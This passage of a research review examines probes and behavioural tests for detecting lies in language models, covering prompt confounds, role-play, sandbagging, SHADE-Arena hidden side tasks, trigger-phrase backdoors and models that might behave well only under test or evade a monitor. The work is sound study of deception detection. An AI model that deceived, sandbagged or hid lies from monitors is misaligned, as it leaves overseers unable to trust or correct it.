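*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that probes transferred much better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. Fine-tuning, which each developer does differently, therefore creates some of the separation between kinds of lie.

### Detecting the prompt instead of the lie

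Sachin Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* provides the clearest case of a probe that detects something other than lying. Kumar asked four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one requesting honest answers and the other false ones. Probes on the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

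However, in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model failed to lie and gave the correct answer. A lie detector should give these failed lies lower scores than real lies, but the probe separated both from honest answers about equally well. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.998 for real lies and 0.999 for failed lies. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probe therefore detected that the model had received a deceptive prompt, whether or not it lied.

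The wording of the answers did not reveal the prompt. A classifier based on word frequencies scored only about 0.56 for the smallest model, 0.55 for the next, and below 0.5 for the two largest. But attention carries information from the prompt to later positions, so the activations at the end of an ordinary answer can still reflect the instructions. A text baseline is a useful control, but it can't rule out this shortcut if it sees only the answers.

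A model told to lie may intend to deceive even when it slips and tells the truth, and a monitor should arguably flag that intention. Kumar allows for this but thinks the identical scores favour the simpler explanation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues lean towards intent in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions (one honest, one deceptive), the factual statements that followed, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on other deception datasets, and the factual statements only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie.

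The result is more believable because it recurs in two model families, but this doesn't show whether the probe detects an intent to lie or only the prompt. In the training data, the same factual statement appears after both instructions, and the label records which instruction preceded it. Changing the instructions changes what the probe has to predict, so a large effect is likely whichever one the probe detects. Evidence for intent would have to come from lies the model wasn't instructed to tell.

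### Changes of style

A monitor in use would have to work on answers in many styles. Kumar trained the probes on plain answers and tested them on eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each. Mean AUROC fell to 0.652 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion, and 0.485 at 27 billion, where the probes did no better than guessing. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the features the probes relied on.

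In the same paper, Kumar trained new probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The mean on those unseen styles was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, and that deception is not inherently harder to detect in large models.

This is probably half right. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. At layer 34, the old probe, trained only on plain answers, already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. So most of the rise from 0.485 came from changing layers, and varied training added the last 0.06. Kumar's training data also still pair every deceptive example with a deceptive prompt, so the new probes may just be better at detecting that prompt when the style changes.

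### False statements in character

Researchers can break the link between prompt and label by putting honest and false answers after the same prompt, which is the main idea of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a British wizard. Each model answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, and the researchers kept only the questions that the assistant got right and the character got wrong.

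Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work on false answers that all followed a character prompt and true answers that all followed the assistant prompt. On Llama, most of the probes separated the two sets with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. When the researchers placed both sets after the character prompt, several probes fell below chance.

They suspected three cues and built a test for each, in which the cue pointed to the false answer.

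- In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model comes to expect another one.
- In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but leaves the model free to disagree.
- In the compliance test, the prompt demands a format such as square brackets. For the question "What is 7+6?", the correct answer appears as "(13)" and breaks the rule, while the wrong answer appears as "[11]" and obeys it.

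The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 1 means that the probe ranks true answers as more honest.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
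| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes did worst on compliance of the three. All but one scored below chance on it, and the exception ranked answers backwards in two other tests, scoring 0.196 on separate prompts and 0.000 on persona belief. The probes evidently treat disobedience as a sign of dishonesty, perhaps because developers train models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also disobeying.

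The new probe was trained on true and false statements, plus questions whose prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt is distinct from telling the truth. Its perfect compliance score is expected because the cue was removed from its training data. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence because its training data contained no characters. It also scored at least 0.900 on both Gemma models, where the older probes often failed more severely.

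The new probe's labels follow the facts, and von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a model that plays an astrologer because the user asked it to would be lying, even though it has misled nobody. The probe is good at detecting falsehoods that the model could have corrected, but the study doesn't show whether it would detect a model that meant to mislead. The three cue tests also don't cover every cue. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

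### Different kinds of lie

Even within one model, a probe for one kind of lie often fails on another. Kumar trained probes on three datasets (the instructed factual lies, role-play, and lies under pressure from the MASK benchmark) and tested each on the other two. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe did fairly well, scoring 0.874 on factual lies and 0.854 on MASK. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe scored 0.774 and 0.222, and the probe for factual lies scored 0.147 on MASK. Kumar refitted the probes at the layer that worked best for the target data and saw no improvement, which would rule out mismatched layers as the explanation. But the figures from that check don't agree with the main results. For what should be the same condition in the largest model, one set averages 0.60 and the other 0.42.

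Kumar also argues that no single direction could detect deception, because probes confined to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That dimension was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The activations may vary most with the topic or length of the answer, so there is no reason to expect this direction to track deception. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The probes' failures to transfer are much better evidence than this test.

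In August 2026 an independent researcher ran a similar grid of tests on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The data were three sets of dialogues released with the Apollo probe, which cover role-play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose). Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.468 over the 30 tests on a different dataset. In all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROC from 0.157 to 0.273. Role-play consists of free conversation and the sandbagging set of multiple-choice answers, so format may explain much of this. Llama 3.3 70B also generated all the text, so the results are weaker evidence about the small models' own lies.

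Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of its parts:

- in the convincing game, a model has instructions to persuade the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human;
- in the gender secret, a model has learned the user's gender in training and denies knowing it;
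- in harm-pressure choice, a model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity because the context is harmful;
- in harm-pressure knowledge report, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous, although it does know.

The linear probes in this study averaged 0.47, as reported earlier, but their scores varied widely. An ordinary linear probe two-thirds of the way through the Mistral model scored 0.84 on the convincing game and 0.13 on the denials of dangerous knowledge. Liars' Bench had already reported 0.12 on those denials for Llama 3.3 70B. The same reversal in two model families suggests a systematic cause.

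Moustafa and colleagues also varied the lies used for training, with fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from a dataset called DolusChat. No kind was best in every case. Near the start of the model, for example, training on exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, and training on omissions worked best for the denials of dangerous knowledge. A mixture of all three was never best. This is weak evidence against varied training, since they used only 1,000 examples and did no significance tests, but it shows that adding a few more kinds of lie doesn't always solve the problem. More elaborate classifiers did not help much either. The two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues averaged 0.48 over the four parts and two depths, against 0.47 for logistic regression.

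These reversals tend to occur when the prompt or the model's training calls for a lie. MASK scenarios pressure the model to lie, and safety training presumably rewards a model for denying that it can help build a weapon. If probes score disobedience as dishonesty, they will rank an obedient lie as more honest than a disobedient truth, and AUROC will drop below 0.5. An example from Natarajan and colleagues fits this explanation. They told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about the software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The explanation is still only a plausible guess, because none of these studies tested it on MASK or on the harm-pressure lies.

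If kinds of lie differ this much, one could build a probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, hoaxes and concealment. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard probe scored 0.689, the best single probe 0.721, and the best specialised probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure overstates the method's performance, because they chose each dataset's probe by its score on that same dataset. When they split the datasets in half, the probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. On artificial examples they generated for each type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three for only eight. Specialised probes help, but even the best averaged under 0.8, and an operator would need to know in advance what kind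 of lie to expect.

### Signs of a signal that carries over

The best counter-evidence suggests that probes fail because they weight the wrong features, even when their training data contain the right ones. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested a probe trained on role-play with Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the role-play activations into principal components, kept the 100 with the most variance, and searched for a small subset on which the probe would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the score on the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data.

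Restricted to subsets of roughly 8 to 15 components, the same kind of probe reached 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the target data. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were not especially useful. Role-play data therefore contain information that helps detect other kinds of lies, but an ordinary probe relies on other features.

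Finding the subset required labelled lies from the target dataset, which aren't available when monitoring for new lies. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to select components without them, by having a language model describe each component from the examples at its two extremes and rate how likely it was to generalise. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap on insider trading (0.881) but only 25% on sandbagging (0.662).

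The subsets also probably do not reveal one general deception signal. Only five components appeared in the subsets for more than one target dataset. If three subsets of the same sizes were drawn at random from 100 components, three or four components would typically appear in more than one, so each dataset may mostly have needed its own features. The search could also have found cues that happen to correlate with deception in the same direction in the role-play and target datasets.

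The August 2026 replication and this study both trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging in Llama 3.1 8B, but they got 0.606 and 0.157. The replication used a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32, which earlier work had found best for transfer. The set-ups may differ in other ways too. But Kumar's results with styles also depended heavily on the layer, so some published failures are probably due as much to a poor choice of layer as to a missing signal. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer explained less than 3% of the variance on Gemma 2 9B, though they compared only three layers, all in roughly the second half of the model.

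A more ambitious reply comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who addressed the cues directly when they built their training set. They drew on 28 families of data and controlled for length and for the number of messages. When they score an answer, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No", and subtract one score from the other. For a linear probe, if the surrounding conversation adds the same vector $c$ to the activations in both cases, then

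$$w\cdot(h_{\text{yes}} + c) - w\cdot(h_{\text{no}} + c) = w\cdot(h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})$$

and the conversation's contribution cancels. Their strongest probe is a small transformer rather than a linear probe, so for that one the cancellation is only approximate.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 with Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an assigned job while secretly pursuing a second task. The honest examples included earlier steps of the same runs, before the agent had begun the secret task. Those steps followed the same instructions, so a probe that merely detected the prompt would have flagged them too. On the matching denials of a hidden goal described earlier, where only one of the two models is lying, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Wording cannot explain that result, but familiarity might, because one model had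 been trained on the goal and the other had not, and a probe could respond to that difference without detecting a lie. Even so, these results are the most serious challenge to the view that probes find only superficial cues.

### Checks for a claimed detector

Researchers would have found most of these confounds if they had matched the honest and dishonest test examples on everything except honesty, using the same system prompt, similar lengths and the same mix of styles. Changing only the subject matter is not enough. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly distinguished lies from honest answers about science and history, but every lie followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

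The test should also include at least one kind of lie that is absent from training, with the layer, the threshold and the direction of the score fixed beforehand. The direction matters because reversing a probe that scores far below 0.5 raises its score. In the August 2026 replication, reversing the backward probes would have raised their scores to between about 0.73 and 0.84. But an operator would need labelled lies of the new kind to know that a probe needed reversing, and the reversed probe would then fail on the lies it had learned from. For the same reason, the lowest score across several kinds of lie is more useful to an operator than the average.

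Honest examples need to include material that sounds deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues noticed that the standard probe flagged many harmless requests for fiction. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the Apollo team's probes on honest texts that superficially resemble deception, including sarcasm, recitation, translation and role-play, and found high rates of false alarms. They warn that villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary or a negative tone may be enough to trigger such a probe.

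Researchers disagree about how to label role-play. Gupta and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags honest role-play, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count it as an error when a probe misses a falsehood spoken in character. A probe could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without any fault in its training. A detector of dishonesty should treat a character's false lines in a story the user requested as honest, while a detector of false statements should flag them.

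## The view that internal states alone cannot establish honesty

Whether a false line spoken in character is a lie depends on how honesty is defined, so better test data would not settle the question. Some researchers think the definition also limits what activations can show. In their view, probes may well be useful, but no pattern of activations can establish by itself that a network is honest or calibrated, whatever its architecture.

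### The argument from identical behaviour

A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a network gives for which inputs. If two networks give the same outputs for every possible input, either both have the property or neither does. They may still compute those outputs in different ways, so a test that reads activations can pass one network and fail the other, in which case it is wrong about one of them.

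Such pairs are easy to make by reordering the entries of a transformer's residual stream and reordering the weights that read and write those entries to match. Every output stays the same, but a fixed probe's score can change. The example probe from earlier, with $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, scored the activations $(2, 1)$ at about 0.88. With the two entries swapped, the sum is $1.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 = 0$ and the score drops to 0.5.

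Refitting the probe solves that problem, but Smith and colleagues describe a case where it wouldn't help. A giant table that stored a language model's reply to every input would reproduce all of the model's lies, but the stored entries would have no common pattern for a probe to learn.

One reply is that nobody trains lookup tables. Smith and colleagues point out that storing every output of GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real network has to handle a vast range of inputs with a limited number of weights, so it must reuse its computations, and a probe may be able to read one of them. Trained networks may therefore be a small, regular subset of possible networks, and an internal test could be reliable for them even though it fails for others.

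This reply refutes the claim that probes can't work, but it means their reliability has to be tested on each new kind of network, such as looped or diffusion models.

The regularity might also be missing from ordinary trained networks. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks without any component that represents them, because the search finds each one anew. They don't think language models work quite like this, though a model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words might come closer. They expect simple kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms by default, which would fit the failures of probes to transfer from one kind of lie to another.

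### Calibration as a property of a set of predictions

The argument is clearest for calibration. Suppose a model attaches 80% confidence to every answer. It gets 80 of 100 geography questions right, for an ECE of 0, and 50 of 100 law questions right, for an ECE of 0.30. On the two sets combined, its accuracy is 0.65 and its ECE is 0.15. The network is the same in all three cases, so whether it is calibrated depends on which questions it is tested on.

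Calibration also depends on what the correct answers are. If a model names a country's prime minister with 95% confidence and someone else then takes office, the answer becomes wrong but the weights and activations stay the same, so inspecting the network alone could not reveal the change.

Activations can still supply a confidence score for each answer, but someone has to compare those scores with the facts to measure calibration. If the scores come from a probe, any calibration belongs to the network and the probe together. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains why with the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions. Similarly, a probe trained to give accurate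 probabilities can extract them from a model that doesn't use those probabilities itself.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest giving models problems with known probabilities. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the statement that a randomly drawn ball is purple should get a probability of 0.4. This would let researchers test probes on uncertain statements, which they can't do with only "true" and "false" labels. The uncle problem would remain.

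### Why honesty is different

Honesty depends on belief, so whether the argument from identical behaviour applies to honesty depends on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. By that standard, two networks that would behave identically in every situation have the same beliefs and are equally honest. Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what is believed. They could say that a model has beliefs but a lookup table that copies its behaviour has none, in which case an internal test might correctly distinguish them.

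Even on Dennett's account, a limited sample of behaviour doesn't determine what a system believes. We usually infer an animal's beliefs from what it does, because we can guess that it wants food or safety. With a language model, we know neither the goals nor the beliefs. A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney may believe it is Canberra and want to mislead, or believe it is Sydney and want to help.

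Asking the model doesn't solve this, because training shapes its reports about itself just as it shapes its other text. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a chat model provides little other evidence. Someone who keeps buying shares shows that they believe prices will rise, whatever they say about the market, but a chat model only produces more text. We also can't use a prompt to take a model outside all context and find out what it "really" thinks. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, since a coding agent's actions can contradict what it says.

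Probes trained on a model's activations can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B, one of which was trained with true and false labels, following a 2023 design by Azaria and Mitchell. These probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions of such statements. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

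The other method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It gives a probe a statement and its negation, and minimizes

$$(1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

where $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the probe's probabilities for the statement and its negation. The first term makes the two add up to 1, and the other stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests the probes met both demands but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not".

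Bürger and colleagues later found a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences, so the experimental failure was at least partly fixable. The conceptual objection is harder to answer. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore meet the consistency requirement just as well as a probe for "true". Labels don't remove the ambiguity, because researchers can confidently label only statements whose truth is well established. Disputed statements could separate truth from common belief, but nobody can be sure how to label them.

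A probe's accuracy also shows only that activations contain information about truth. Drawing on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann add that for a pattern of activations to represent truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. Marks and Tegmark's experiments provide some evidence of use, since adding their truth direction changed how the model labelled statements. The possibility of error makes probes harder to score. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would label that statement true, and a test based on the facts would count the label as the probe's mistake.

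Language models may still have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that tracking the truth may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

### Three ways to mislabel a lie

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know to be lies. They usually get these by comparing a model's answers across contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses data in which a reply is labelled a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Smith and colleagues identify three ways such labels can be wrong.

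A false answer may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead causes a false belief, but unlike a poker player who bluffs, it probably isn't acting on any view of what its audience thinks. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum. To tell a reflex from a bluff, researchers have to vary the situation. If a dog whines at the door to get a game in the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is a more likely explanation than an attempt to deceive.

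The difference is harder to see in a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model acquired a habit of phrasing.

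A false answer may also be part of a story. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the President about a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, though the model may have taken the request for a writing exercise. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt most likely had, because asking outright whether the prompt was realistic might have made the model suspicious. Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

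Another case involved an early version of a Liars' Bench test, since revised. The user asked a multiple-choice question, demanded a single letter and said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it probably did not mean to deceive the user.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, and found it very difficult to make the model drop the claim. In MASK, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop its character. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect, so obedience to the system prompt probably doesn't fully explain the result. If Gemini's belief about its identity changed, "I am Qwen" is false but honest. But a determined liar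 would also stick to its story, so questioning is least reliable against determined liars, where researchers need it most.

These problems affect a large share of the data. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. The figure was 46% for "self-sycophancy", where a model judges a message differently if it is presented as the model's own. GPT-5 may be wrong too, but disagreement on that scale limits what we can conclude from a detector's score.

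In one of their tests, Hopkins and colleagues mark a wrong multiple-choice answer with a star. Some models choose that answer and then justify it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. The researchers originally treated this as a lie about the model's reasoning. They now suggest that the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about the star's influence, in which case the model is not hiding anything.

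A detector that looks only for knowing falsehoods, and not for intent to deceive, still depends on what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems. It could also miss deception that involves no falsehood. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

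### The circularity of proving a lie

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by training a model to hold a known belief and deny it, but they would then have to show that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore use only lies that they already have some way to detect.

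Their survey of seven families of trained models found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One family was trained to underperform on tests, and its own creators had written that the models probably didn't think of themselves as underperforming.

A team can partly avoid this circularity by establishing a belief in one setting and testing the detector in another, as Cooney and colleagues did with 13 models whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers contradicted. But the resulting score measures performance on lies that at least one method can expose. Those lies may also be easier for other methods to detect, and the score is little evidence of how well the detector would work on lies that no other method exposes.

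How much this circularity matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope can be met by a detector that responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, and researchers can check misbehaviour directly. The strong hope requires proof of what the model believes, so the circularity is a much more serious obstacle.

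### A lie detector that uses only answers

If honesty has to show in behaviour, one could test for it by questioning the model. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently. After a suspected lie, they ask 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. Twenty-four concern lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. They reset the conversation after each question so that no answer influences the next.

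The answers form a list of 48 ones and zeros, which the detector uses in place of the activations in an ordinary linear probe, so it needs no access to a model's internals. It also needs no translation between models, because each entry is the answer to the same question for every model, while the entries of an activation vector have no fixed meaning across models. The detector's weights could be applied unchanged to a state-space or diffusion model, provided that it can answer questions and the tester can reset the conversation.

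Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, using 1,792 true and false answers obtained by instructing the model to be honest or to lie. They then applied the detector elsewhere without retraining it.

| Model tested | Source of the lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new topics | Instructions to lie | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, scenarios such as sales | An incentive, but no instruction | 0.76 |
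| Alpaca-7B | Instructions to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B | Instructions to lie | 0.80 |
| GPT-3, four versions | Fine-tuning | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions | Fine-tuning | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions | Fine-tuning | 0.46 to 1.00 |

This is impressive transfer for such a simple method, but the paper's phrase "unseen architectures" overstates the breadth of the test, because all these models are transformers, and Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. The detector also failed when GPT-3.5 agreed with a user's wrong suggestion (0.42). Replacing each yes or no with the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers raised that score to 0.74, but this requires access to the model's output probabilities.

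The detector seems to measure a disposition to lie, since its output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. It doesn't simply respond to falsehood, because the predicted probability of a lie stayed low when Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones. It could also raise a false alarm when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet answered anything, much like the probes that Kumar found to be detecting the prompt.

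Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that the detector's success on the fine-tuned models rules out clues in the prompt, because those models received no instruction to lie. But the fine-tuning taught each model to be truthful as "Assistant 1" and to lie as "Assistant 2", and one of these names introduced every answer. The detector may therefore have responded to the liar's role instead of the individual lie.

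The behavioural method also has the problem of labels. It treats a model's answer under an ordinary prompt as its belief, so all of Smith and colleagues' points about reflexes and role-play apply to it. Some of the experiments would also have needed a different threshold, and setting one requires labelled lies. Cooney and colleagues later found that the method did no better than guessing on their models trained to lie.

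### Models that behave well only when tested

People who favour probes have a strong answer to all this, which is that a behavioural test can't catch a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the testers use, and suppose that

$$N_1(x) = N_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in E$$

Any test based only on these outputs must give the same result for $N_1$ and $N_2$, even if $N_2$ lies whenever the input is outside $E$. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about alignment in general, and adds that collecting more data under the same test conditions doesn't help by itself. Researchers have built models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong.

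The argument from identical behaviour depends on two networks agreeing on every possible input, which no tester can observe. Networks with identical test records may still differ in honesty, since a capable model that recognized the 48 questions as a test could answer them as an honest model would. An internal test that passes one network and fails the other could therefore classify both correctly.

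A probe has to pass a test before anyone can rely on it, and Cooney and colleagues warn that a model might make its lies easy to detect during that test and tell subtler ones afterward. But deceiving a probe would require more concealment than deceiving a questioner, because the model would have to keep any sign of the lie out of the activations that the probe reads, as well as out of its answers.

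## Whether a probe trained on one model works on another

If two models represent truth in matching ways, a probe trained on one should work on the other once their activations are aligned. Without alignment, the probe should fail even if the models represent truth in matching ways, because their activations use different coordinates.

### Why an unmodified probe fails

Reordering the entries of a model's residual stream, along with the weights that use them, leaves its behaviour unchanged but can change a probe's score. The same is true of any rotation. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we replace $h$ with $Rh$, where $R$ is a rotation, and replace $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, then

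$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$$

and the next layer computes the same numbers as before. Someone who did this throughout a transformer would get a model with different activations but the same output for every input. (Transformers also rescale each vector between layers. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it need not interfere with that step.)

A two-dimensional example shows how a rotation can change a probe's output. The probe $w = (1, 0)$ returns the first entry of a state, so it gives 0.8 for the state $(0.8, 0.6)$. A rotation by 90 degrees turns $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, so the state becomes $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and the probe gives −0.6. If positive scores mean "honest", the probe's classification has flipped, although the model's behavior is unchanged.

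Two training runs that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same coordinates. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a probe trained on one model will therefore usually be nearly perpendicular to the direction that would work in the other, and its AUROC there should be close to 0.5.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The three models have vectors of the same length, so a probe trained on one can run on another without adjustment. Deng and colleagues trained three kinds of detector to spot hallucinations, meaning answers that commit to something false. All three did well on the model that supplied their training data but performed close to chance on the other two.

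Models that descend from a common parent are an exception. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the child keeps the parent's coordinates and its attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that fetch information from earlier text. For example, head 5 of layer 12 in a chat model descends from head 5 of layer 12 in its base model. If the base model's head carries information about truth, the chat model's head probably does too. Liu and colleagues relied on this kind of inheritance when they moved probes from LLaMA2-7B to a fine-tuned copy. Llama and Qwen have no such inheritance, because heads with the same number in the two models have no common origin.

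### Lining up two models

Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which avoid relying on each model's own coordinates. Researchers run a fixed set of texts, called anchors, through both models. They then describe every other activation by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation, and train the probe on those similarities.

In the two-dimensional example, let the anchors have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The state $(0.8, 0.6)$ has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the anchors, so its code is $(0.8, 0.6)$. After the 90-degree rotation, the anchors are at $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and the state is at $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The cosines are still 0.8 and 0.6, so a probe that reads the code gives the same score. The code also has one entry per anchor however many dimensions the model's activations have, so the same probe can read codes from models of different sizes.

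But some differences between models do change the cosines. Suppose the second model's first entry is ten times as large as the first model's. The state becomes $(8, 0.6)$, the anchors become $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the code changes to about $(1.00, 0.07)$. Relative representations therefore work best when two models differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

An affine map can deal with uneven stretching. Researchers run ordinary text through models A and B and use regression to find a matrix and an offset that predict one model's activations from the other's:

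$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c$$

They fit each map separately and need no labels for either. To use A's probe in B, one substitutes the second map into the probe's score:

$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (N h_B + c) = (N^{\top} w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot c$$

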